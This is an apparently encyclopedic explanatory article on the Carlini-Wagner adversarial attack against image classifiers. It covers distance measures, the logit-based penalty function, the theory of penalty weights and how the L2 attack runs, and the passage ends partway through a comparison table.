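# The Carlini-Wagner attack and its confidence margin

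## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and distance

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a method for finding the smallest change to an image that makes a neural network give it a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) to test whether networks that seem hard to fool really are. It has three versions, one for each of three common ways to measure the size of a change. A setting called the confidence margin controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the score of every other label.

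### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change such a file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, on the 0-to-1 scale.

Carlini and Wagner ran their experiments on three public image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes, at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, also in ten classes, at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet network they attacked, Inception v3, takes images at 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

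The network turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. Here $Z(x)_i$ is the logit of class $i$ on image $x$. The logits depend on the network's weights, which are the numbers that training sets. The label is the class with the largest logit.

To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

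Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and ship, gives a photograph the logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, since only the differences matter. Softmax also compresses large differences between logits. With logits of 30, 10 and 0, the probability of "cat" is about two parts in a billion below 1, and raising the dog logit from 10 to 12 barely changes it. An attacker who looks only at probabilities can therefore miss significant changes in the logits.

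Suppose the attacker's target label is "dog". The logit gap is the target's logit minus the largest other logit, here 1 − 3 = −2. The classifier outputs "dog" once the gap is positive.

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how badly the network does on a given label. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. In the example it is 0.17 for "cat", 2.17 for "dog" and 3.17 for "ship". Training lowers the cross-entropy of the correct labels over a large set of images.

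The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images on which their logits tie for highest. A two-class linear classifier with weight vector $w$ computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and uses the sign to choose the label. Its boundary is flat, and the straight-line distance from an image $x$ to it is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. A neural network's boundary curves through thousands of dimensions, and there is no such formula for the distance to it, so attacks have to search for a nearby image on the other side.

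### Gradient descent on the image

Training works by gradient descent. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* that early attacks on neural networks used the same gradients to update the input instead of the weights.

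The attacker freezes the network, picks a loss that is low when the network gives the wrong answer, and computes how that loss changes with each pixel. If the loss is the cross-entropy of "dog" in the example above, its rates of change with respect to the three logits are 0.844 for cat, −0.886 for dog and 0.042 for ship. Descent therefore pushes the dog logit up and the cat logit down, and barely changes the ship logit. Backpropagation carries these rates back through the layers to the pixels. The attacker shifts the pixels slightly to lower the loss, keeps them between 0 and 1, and repeats. This may not find the best possible image, because descent can settle in a local minimum, a point where every small step raises the loss although a better image exists further away.

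All this needs white-box access, which for Carlini and Wagner means complete knowledge of the network's architecture and parameters. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but the US standards body NIST (2025) says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. An attacker with black-box access sees only the network's outputs, but can still make adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target network.

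### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The idea of fooling a classifier on purpose is older. NIST dates the early known cases to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. It also credits a group led by Biggio with independently finding gradient-based attacks in 2013. The results on image networks were so odd because the changes were often too small for a person to notice.

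In this attack, an adversarial example is an image close to an original one but labelled wrongly by the classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the term by resemblance to a valid input as humans see it. No formula captures that resemblance exactly, so the attack uses closeness as a stand-in.

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, the target class $t$, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. The difference matters most on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Carlini and Wagner used only targeted attacks, reasoning that an attacker who wants any wrong label can run a targeted attack against each class in turn and keep the closest result. They call this result the "best case". Their "average case" picks the target at random among the wrong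 labels, and their "worst case" uses the target that was hardest to reach. On ImageNet, trying all 999 wrong labels for every image would have taken too much computation, so they sampled 100.

### Three ways to measure a change

Let $\delta$ be the perturbation, the list of differences between the changed image and the original. Carlini and Wagner built a version of the attack for each of these distances:

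- The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that changed, however much each one changed.
- The $L_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

Changing a four-pixel grey-scale image from (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40) to (0.20, 0.53, 0.86, 0.40) adds the perturbation (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0). Two pixels changed, so the $L_0$ distance is 2. The $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$, and the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.04.

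On a full-sized image the three can disagree sharply about which of two changes is smaller. Shift every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.04 and the $L_\infty$ distance is still 0.04, while the $L_2$ distance is 1.12 and the $L_0$ distance is 784. Turn one pixel from black to white instead and all three distances equal 1. By $L_\infty$ the single pixel is by far the larger change, by $L_0$ it is by far the smaller, and by $L_2$ there is little between them. A statement that a network resists changes up to some size therefore means little until it names the distance. (Colour adds a wrinkle for $L_0$. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changed, whereas some earlier work counts each colour value separately.)

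There are arguments for each choice of distance. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies $L_\infty$ by the precision of image files, since a sensible classifier should not change its answer if every pixel changes by less than the file can record. Carlini and Wagner do not choose a best distance, and say that none perfectly measures what people see as similar.

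For a given distance measure, the minimum distance of an image is the distance to its nearest adversarial example, which a minimum-distance attack tries to find. A fixed-budget attack searches for the worst misclassification within a norm bound $\varepsilon$, the largest distance allowed.

### The attacks that came before

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest adversarial example under $L_2$. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that can keep pixels between 0 and 1, to minimise a weighted sum of the distance and the target's cross-entropy. They repeated the search with different weightings. The method found adversarial examples but was slow.

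Goodfellow and colleagues wanted speed. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the gradient's sign:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x, y))$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, so the step raises the loss; a targeted version uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step. The method rests on an argument about why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score increases it by $\varepsilon m n$. If the average magnitude is 0.1, changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.01 can therefore raise the score by about 3. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the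 same thing to happen. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, their single step gave a simple one-layer classifier on MNIST an error rate of 99.9%.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) replaced the single step with many small ones, clipping the image after each so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes this as projected gradient descent (PGD) and starts it from many random points near the image. That paper appeared after the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD is the standard fixed-budget attack.

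Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses the $L_0$ distance. It uses gradients to score each pair of pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's output and lower the others. It then changes the highest-scoring pair and repeats until the label changes or too many pixels have changed. On MNIST, it reached the chosen target 97% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784.

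DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an untargeted attack, is the closest forerunner in spirit to the Carlini-Wagner attack. It treats the network as linear around the current image, uses the distance formula for flat boundaries to move the image to the nearest one, and repeats from the new position until the label changes.

### What a failed attack can tell

In this literature, robustness means how far an image has to move before the classifier gets it wrong. Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to measure it. The first is to prove a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Such proofs were hard to carry out in 2016, and every attempt until then had relied on approximations. The second is to attack the network, which gives an upper bound. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, the minimum distance is at most 0.5, but there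 could still be a closer example at 0.1.

How tight the bound is therefore depends entirely on how good the search is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already warned that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions. They compared two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, by the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation that fooled them, relative to the size of the image. GoogLeNet looked more robust under the fast gradient sign method, at 0.047 against 0.035 for CaffeNet. DeepFool found far smaller perturbations for both and reversed the order, with 0.0019 for GoogLeNet and 0.0027 for CaffeNet. The comparison is a little unfair to the fast method, which was designed for $L_\infty$, but relying on it would still have meant choosing the less robust network.

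DeepFool's bounds were also loose. Carlini and Wagner ran their own implementation of it on CIFAR-10, and its average distance was 0.85, compared with 0.17 for their $L_2$ attack in the best case. That figure needs care because their CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and an image it already mislabels needs no change. On ImageNet they used only images the network had labelled correctly, and the distance still fell from 0.91 with DeepFool to 0.32 with their attack.

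Weak attacks can also fail outright, and this is the more dangerous error. Carlini and Wagner ran the fast gradient sign method against a random target on MNIST, searching over every step size, and it succeeded on only 42% of images. The iterated version and their own $L_\infty$ attack both succeeded on every image. Someone who ran only the weak attack could wrongly conclude that most of the images cannot be altered to be classified as the target.

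Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network, prompted Carlini and Wagner's work because it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The drop could mean either that the retrained networks had few adversarial examples near their images, or that the examples were still there and the attacks no longer found them. To tell which, Carlini and Wagner needed a search that would seldom miss an adversarial example if one existed.

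## From a misclassification constraint to a loss that can be minimised

Carlini and Wagner start from the same minimum-distance problem as Szegedy and colleagues. For an original image $x$ and a target class $t$:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta)\\ \text{such that}\quad & C(x+\delta)=t\\ & x+\delta\in[0,1]^n\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the chosen distance, $C(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to $x$, and the last line keeps all $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1.

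Gradient descent cannot use the misclassification constraint, because a label stays the same throughout a region of images and then jumps at the decision boundary. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. The label "cat" does not indicate where the "dog" region begins or how far away it is.

Fixed-budget attacks avoid this difficulty because they constrain the distance instead, which they can enforce by clipping or a similar simple correction after each step. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) points out that no such correction exists for a constraint on the network's prediction. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, describe two main ways around the problem. One treats the boundary as flat at each step, much as DeepFool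 does. The other replaces the constraint with a penalty in the objective for violating it, as Szegedy and colleagues did and as the Carlini-Wagner attack does.

### A penalty for missing the target

The first step is to replace the label with a number that changes gradually. Carlini and Wagner look for a function $f$ that is at most 0 exactly when the attack succeeds:

$$C(x+\delta)=t \iff f(x+\delta)\le 0$$

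The constraint is now $f(x+\delta)\le 0$. Nothing about the problem has changed, but $f$ has a slope that descent can follow. The second step moves $f$ into the objective:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathcal{D}(x,x+\delta)+c\cdot f(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The positive number $c$ is the penalty weight. At $c=0$ the best choice is to leave the image alone, and as $c$ grows, missing the target costs more. (Szegedy and colleagues put the weight on the distance instead, so in their version a smaller number pushes harder towards the target.)

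Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for $f$. The one they chose, $f_6$, works on the logits:

$$f_6(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

$f_6$ is the logit gap with its sign reversed and then any negative value set to zero. If the target's logit is 2 below the largest other logit, $f_6$ is 2. If the target's logit is the largest, $f_6$ is 0, regardless of the size of the gap. An exact tie also gives 0, so $f_6=0$ does not quite guarantee that the input is classified as the target. The finished attack uses a version of $f_6$ that includes the confidence margin $\kappa$, and the two are the same at $\kappa=0$.

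### A linear example

Take an image with two pixels and ignore the limits on their values. The target's logit starts 10 below its only rival. Adding one unit to the first pixel raises the logit gap by 3, and adding one unit to the second raises it by 4:

$$\text{gap} = -10 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$$

The gradient $(3,4)$ has length 5, so the gap can rise by at most 5 per unit of distance, and the boundary is 10/5 = 2 away. With squared $L_2$ distance, the attack minimises

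$$\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+c\cdot\max(10-3\delta_1-4\delta_2,\;0)$$

While the target class scores lower than another class, the gradient of this loss is $2\delta - c\,(3,4)$. It is zero at $\delta=\tfrac{c}{2}(3,4)$, which is $2.5c$ away from the original image.

- With $c=0.4$ the best perturbation is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The image moves by 1, the gap is still −5, and the attack fails.
- With $c=0.8$ it is $(1.2, 1.6)$. The image moves by 2 and lands on the boundary.
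- With any larger $c$ it is still $(1.2, 1.6)$. Short of the boundary, the penalty outweighs the distance and pushes the image on. Beyond the boundary the penalty is zero, and the distance term pulls the image back.

With plain distance, each unit of movement towards the boundary adds 1 to the distance term and subtracts $5c$ from the term weighted by $c$, so the best perturbation is zero for any $c$ below 0.2 and reaches the boundary for any $c$ above it. With squared distance, the image moves further as $c$ grows until it reaches the boundary. Carlini and Wagner write the general problem with plain distance but use the square in their $L_2$ attack.

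### The seven candidates

Three of the candidates use the softmax probabilities $F(x')$ directly. Writing $(e)^+$ for $\max(e,0)$ and $\mathrm{softplus}(e)$ for $\log(1+\exp(e))$, a smooth version of the same cut-off, they are:

$$\begin{aligned} f_2(x')&=\big(\max_{i\ne t}F(x')_i-F(x')_t\big)^+\\ f_3(x')&=\mathrm{softplus}\big(\max_{i\ne t}F(x')_i-F(x')_t\big)-\log 2\\ f_4(x')&=\big(0.5-F(x')_t\big)^+\end{aligned}$$

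The function $f_2$ measures how far the target class's probability is below the largest other probability, and $f_3$ is a smooth version of $f_2$. The function $f_4$ is stricter than the definition requires. With ten classes, the target can have the highest probability at 0.3, but $f_4$ reaches zero only when that probability reaches 0.5.

Two candidates use logits. One is $f_6$, and the other is its smooth version:

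$$f_7(x')=\mathrm{softplus}\big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t\big)-\log 2$$

The remaining two use the logarithm of the target's probability, and both contain misprints:

$$f_1(x')=-\mathrm{loss}_{F,t}(x')+1,\qquad f_5(x')=-\log\big(2F(x')_t-2\big)$$

$\mathrm{loss}_{F,t}$ is the cross-entropy of the target, $-\log F(x')_t$. It is small when the target is likely, so $f_1$ as printed is highest when the attack succeeds completely, and minimising it would drive the image away from the target. The logarithm in $f_5$ is undefined because the probability $F(x')_t$ cannot exceed 1, so $2F(x')_t-2$ is never positive.

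The misprints seem to have arisen when the authors rewrote formulas from an earlier version of the paper. That version gave the functions for an untargeted attack, in terms of the correct label $s$, as $-\mathrm{loss}_{F,s}+1$ and $-\log(2-2F_s)$. Both fall as the correct label becomes less likely, as they should. The targeted forms should then be $\mathrm{loss}_{F,t}-1$ and $-\log(2F_t)$. Carlini's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), repeats both misprints.

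The repaired $f_1$ still does not quite meet the definition. It reaches zero when the target's probability is about 0.37, but another class could have 0.6 and be the predicted class. The repaired $f_5$ reaches zero at 0.5, like $f_4$. Where the zero falls matters little for $f_1$ and $f_5$, because adding a constant to the loss does not move its minimum.

### The comparison on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tried every candidate on 1,000 random MNIST instances, with three ways of keeping pixels valid. For each instance they ran 20 rounds of a search for $c$, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. The table gives the success rate and the mean $L_2$ distance of successful attacks when a change of variables keeps the pixels valid.

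| Function | Based on | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3$ | probabilities, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4$ | target's probability | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| $f_5$ | log of target's probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
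| $f_6$ | logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | logits, smoothed | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

In the average case, $f_2$ failed on 56% of the instances. Its mean distance excludes those failures, so the fact that it is lower than that of $f_6$ (3.22 against 3.47) does not show that $f_2$ is better. The mean distance for $f_2$ even falls as the targets get harder, from 4.55 to 2.93, presumably because only the easiest instances still succeed. Clipping the pixels after every step instead raised its average-case success rate to 74%, but also raised the mean distance to 15.06, more than half the largest possible $L_2$ distance between two MNIST images (28, from all black to all white).

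Carlini reports the same ranking on CIFAR-10. The untargeted functions showed a similar pattern in the earlier version of the paper. $f_5$, $f_6$ and $f_7$ succeeded every time, at mean distances of 1.11, 1.11 and 1.13, while the three functions based on raw probabilities succeeded on 53% to 78% of instances.

The lead of $f_6$ over $f_5$ is only about 3% in the average case, as the formulas would suggest. The logarithm undoes most of what softmax does to the logits, so when the target is far behind, the negative logarithm of its probability is nearly the same as the amount by which its logit trails. In the earlier cat, dog and ship example, the dog logit trails by 2 and the cross-entropy of "dog" is 2.17. With only two classes, the repaired $f_5$ and $f_7$ are the same function.

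The result for $f_1$ is harder to explain. Once repaired, $f_1$ and $f_5$ differ only by a constant and have the same gradient everywhere, so they should give the same distances, but the table lists 4.35 for $f_1$ and 3.58 for $f_5$. The code behind the $f_1$ row must have differed in a way the printed formulas do not show, so that row is weak evidence against cross-entropy itself. The evidence against raw probabilities is much stronger.

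### Why raw probabilities fail

Carlini followed the straight line from each original image to its adversarial example for the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along that line, the target class's logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start and steep near the boundary.

Suppose there are two classes and the target's logit is 14 below the other's. Reducing the gap to 13 raises the target's probability by about 0.0000014. Moving the target's logit from 0.5 below the other to 0.5 above it raises the probability by 0.245, about 170,000 times as much, even though both steps change the difference between the logits by 1.

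No single penalty weight suits both ends of such a curve. In the linear example, $f_4$ has the same nearest adversarial example as $f_6$, at distance 2, and any $c$ slightly above 8 makes that point the best solution. But descent from the original image doesn't reach it, because $f_4$ is so flat near the start that the distance term stops the image almost at once unless $c$ exceeds about 650. With a weight that large, the penalty's gradient is about 200 times that of the distance term once the image nears the boundary. With $f_6$, the penalty has the same slope all the way, and $c=0.8$ is enough throughout.

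Carlini's measurements on real networks show the same effect on a larger scale. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$, or one millionth, near the original image and about $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. With plain distance, the first step lowers the loss only if $c$ exceeds one divided by the gradient, so $c$ must be about a million at the start, although 2 would be enough at the end. When Carlini searched over weights from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average weight for $f_4$ was $10^6$. With a weight that large, the attack greedily follows whichever direction lowers $f$ fastest, almost regardless of distance, and finds an adversarial example further away than necessary.

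Carlini gives the two gradient figures for $f_1$ and says that the argument for $f_1$ and $f_4$ is similar. The argument fits $f_4$ well but does not fit textbook cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the target's logit is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely. This is another reason to suspect that the $f_1$ in the experiment was not plain cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy can also fail for numerical reasons. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a confident network can produce probabilities that round to exactly 0 or 1. The computed gradient is then zero even though the true gradient is not. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a test on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image with the logit objective. With objectives based on softmax or cross-entropy,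 it failed on some images where the cross-entropy was numerically zero.

Defensive distillation produces this condition on a large scale. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits of a distilled MNIST network were roughly a hundred times larger than usual, and that the softmax gradient usually rounded to zero. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues failed on this network with cross-entropy but worked when they replaced cross-entropy with their logit objective. Since the optimiser was the same in both runs, the cross-entropy objective caused the failure.

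The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a different reason for preferring $f_6$. Once the target class scores highest, $f_6$ is zero and the algorithm only has to reduce the distance, whereas cross-entropy keeps rewarding extra confidence. This difference is real but cannot explain much of the MNIST comparison, because $f_5$ and $f_7$ also reward extra confidence and did almost as well as $f_6$. The cut-off at zero has more effect on how carefully the attacker has to choose $c$.

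### When the two problems have the same answer

Carlini and Wagner state without proof that the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent, meaning that some $c$ gives both the same optimal solution. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, sets out the theory needed to check this claim. A penalty is exact if, above some finite weight, the penalised problem has the same optimal solutions as the constrained one. The theory covers penalties that are zero where the constraint holds and positive everywhere else. Apart from ties, $f_2$ and $f_6$ are of this kind. So is $f_4$, for its stricter constraint. The other four can go below zero, so the theory does not cover them.

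The argument for $f_6$ is short. Let $h(p)$ be the smallest distance (squared, for the $L_2$ attack) at which the target trails by $p$ or less. The attacker wants $h(0)$, the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Letting the target trail a little makes the task easier, so $h(p)$ is at most $h(0)$. Now suppose that each unit of $p$ saves at most some fixed amount $L$ of distance:

$$h(p)\ \ge\ h(0)-L\,p$$

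Take any image on which the target trails by $p>0$. Its distance is at least $h(p)$ and its penalty is $cp$, so its total loss is at least

$$h(p)+c\,p\ \ge\ h(0)+(c-L)\,p$$

If $c$ is larger than $L$, every image on which the attack fails has a loss greater than $h(0)$. The nearest adversarial example has a lower loss than any of these, because its penalty is zero and its loss is exactly $h(0)$. Its loss is also lower than that of every other successful image, unless that image is equally close.

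In the linear example, $h(p)=\left(\frac{10-p}{5}\right)^2$. At $p=0$, $h$ is 4 and falls at a rate of 0.8, so $L=0.8$, the same threshold as before.

Dolgopolik proves that a condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient. The penalised loss must have a lower bound, and $h$ must not fall infinitely steeply at $p=0$. The lower bound is automatic here because neither distance nor $f_6$ can be negative. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) shows that, under fairly natural assumptions, a penalised loss with a lower bound and a finite number of variables, such as pixels, is exact if it is exact at each of the best solutions. For the attack, these are the nearest adversarial examples.

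An infinitely steep fall occurs if the logit gap flattens out just as it reaches zero. Suppose that at distance $s$ the target's logit is $(2-s)^2$ below the highest logit, until the two are equal at $s=2$. The loss $s^2+c\,(2-s)^2$ is smallest at $s=2c/(1+c)$, which is 1 for $c=1$, 1.8 for $c=9$ and 1.98 for $c=99$, and stays below 2 for every finite $c$. Squaring $f_6$ would cause the same problem on every network. Dolgopolik notes that an exact penalty must in general have a kink where it reaches zero, because a smooth penalty is flat there, and stopping slightly short would reduce the distance term by more than it raised the penalty.

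The condition does hold for the networks that Carlini and Wagner mainly study, which use the ReLU function. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, with finitely many pieces, and so is its logit gap. On each piece, the target logit either trails by at least some fixed amount or catches up at a steady rate, so $h$ cannot fall infinitely steeply. The equivalence claim is therefore correct for $f_6$ on such a network, provided that at least one valid image gets the target label. The proof does not establish how large $c$ has to be, and it could be enormous where the slopes are very small.

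The smooth functions need a more exact choice of weight. In the linear example, $f_7$ puts the image on the boundary only at $c=1.6$. Doubling the weight moves the image to a distance of about 2.2, and multiplying it by ten moves the image to 2.54. On a nonlinear network, there may be no weight that puts the image on the boundary, because a slight increase in $c$ can make the best solution jump from an image that fails to one well past the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues likewise noted that their own penalty would give the exact answer for convex losses but gives only an approximation for neural networks.

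### What descent does with a large weight

Exactness concerns the best solution over all valid images, but gradient descent can stop at a local minimum where the attack has failed.

Suppose an image can move only along a line, and the target class trails by 10 at the start, by 4 at distance 1, by 6 at distance 2 and by 0 at distance 3, changing linearly in between. If the loss uses squared distance and $c$ is above 2, the best solution is the adversarial example at distance 3. However, for every $c$ above one third, the loss also has a local minimum at distance 1. Descent in small steps from the original image stops there, and raising $c$ makes that minimum harder to escape.

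Dolgopolik discusses conditions that would rule out such traps, but calls these conditions very restrictive. A typical condition requires that, from every image on which the attack fails, some small valid step reduces the penalty at a fixed rate or faster. The way networks are built and trained does not guarantee this. Liang and colleagues therefore warn that a penalty method may return a solution that violates the original constraint, which for this attack means an image without the target label.

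Large weights also cause trouble when the path is clear. In the linear example, the first step of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves the image by 0.04 when $c=0.8$ and by 4, twice the distance to the boundary, when $c=80$. The distance term then reduces the image's displacement from the original by 2% per step until the image crosses back over the boundary, where the penalty pushes it out by another 4. Adam rescales its steps, which makes the movement less erratic, but the penalty still dominates their direction.

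Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with the weight on $f_6$ fixed at values between 0.01 and 100. The attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1 and always succeeded with weights above 1, but those larger weights produced adversarial examples further from the original images. In theory, any weight above the threshold has the same best solution, so the extra distance must come from the optimiser failing to find it.

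*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the example of a single MNIST image attacked by a later method that changes its penalty weight as it runs. Without smoothing, the weight repeatedly spiked, the penalty dominated the loss, and the perturbation grew. The final $L_2$ distance was 2.13, compared with 1.71 when a moving average smoothed the weight.

Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest weight at which the attack succeeds, so that descent reduces distance and penalty together. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they could find for the same image using any weight, and in 98% it was within 30%. Both distances come from the same search, so these figures do not measure how close either is to the true minimum.

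The right weight also varies between networks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* reports that networks trained on adversarial examples often need a larger one. A fixed value of $c$ that works well on an ordinary network could therefore fail on one of these and make it look more robust than it is. The attack avoids this by searching for a new value for every image.

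## How the L2, L0 and L∞ attacks run

The $L_2$ attack minimises the squared distance plus $f_6$, a weighted penalty for missing the target. The $L_0$ attack runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels. The $L_\infty$ attack keeps $f_6$ but replaces the squared distance with a penalty on large changes.

### The L2 attack step by step

Carlini and Wagner write the changed image as $x'=\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$ and search for the $w$ that minimises

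$$\big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2 + c\cdot f\big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

Here $f$ is $f_6$, with the confidence margin set to 0. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a target class $t$ other than the correct label.
2. Replace each pixel by $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, where $w_i$ can be any number, and set $w$ so that the search starts at the original image.
3. Pick a small penalty weight $c$ and run Adam on $w$.
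4. Check the label after every step, and keep the nearest image so far that the network labels $t$.
5. Raise $c$ if the run found no adversarial example, lower it if the run found one, and run Adam again.
6. Repeat the search from random points near the original image.
7. Round the best image to whole pixel values. If rounding changes its label, repair the image by changing one pixel value at a time.

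Step 4 matters because the last image of a run may not be a success. With a large weight, the image can keep crossing back and forth over the boundary, as in the linear example. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes this oscillation as a main reason the attack takes so long to converge.

To choose the weight $c$, the L2 attack in *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) starts at 0.001 and multiplies by ten until a run succeeds. From then on, it tries the midpoint between the largest weight that failed and the smallest that worked. Each run starts from the original image and takes up to 10,000 Adam steps. By default, the program tries nine weights.

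In the earlier linear example with two pixels, the attack works at any weight above 0.8. If descent found the best solution every time, the nine weights would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.775, 0.8875, 0.831 and 0.803. On a real network, a run can fail even though a smaller weight would have worked, which sends the binary search in the wrong direction. This does little harm because the program keeps the successful image closest to the original from all nine runs. If all nine runs fail, the last weight is 100,000 and the program returns a uniform grey image, so users need to check how the network labels the returned image.

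The restarts in step 6 help the search avoid getting stuck in local minima. Carlini and Wagner draw the starting points at random from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the nearest adversarial example found so far. In the earlier example of an image that can move only along a line, descent from the original stops at distance 1, but a start beyond distance 2 would lead to the adversarial example at distance 3 if the weight is large enough. However, the radius is undefined until the search has found an adversarial example, so the restarts mainly help to improve an existing one.

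Carlini's program implements only the first five steps. It does not include random restarts or rounding.

### Three ways to keep pixels valid

A gradient step can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of preventing this.

Projection takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel back into the valid range. It works less well with optimisers such as Adam, which base each step on running averages of past gradients, because those averages do not account for the clipping.

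Clipping inside the loss leaves the variables unchanged and clips only the copy that enters the network. If a variable reaches 1.3, the network receives 1. Moving the variable to 1.2 or 1.4 doesn't change the network's output, so the penalty has a zero gradient for that pixel, even if a darker pixel would lower the penalty.

The finished attack uses the change of variables, which avoids clipping. The values of $\tanh$ lie between −1 and 1, so $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i)+1)$ lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$. Adam can therefore update $w$ without constraints.

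The drawback is that gradients shrink near the ends of the range. A small change in $w_i$ moves the pixel by $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$ times as much, which is 0.5 at mid-grey and 0.02 at a pixel value of 0.01. A pixel that is exactly black or white would need an infinite $w_i$, and most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly black. Carlini's program shrinks the range very slightly, which puts a black pixel at $w_i=-7.6$, where a change in $w_i$ moves the pixel only about a millionth as far as at mid-grey.

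Plain gradient descent moves such a pixel extremely slowly at first. Adam divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient, which cancels much of the shrinkage. This may partly explain why Adam converged much faster than plain descent or descent with momentum in Carlini and Wagner's tests, although all three methods found equally good adversarial examples.

With $f_6$, every method of keeping pixels valid succeeded on all 1,000 MNIST instances. The mean distances were:

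| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
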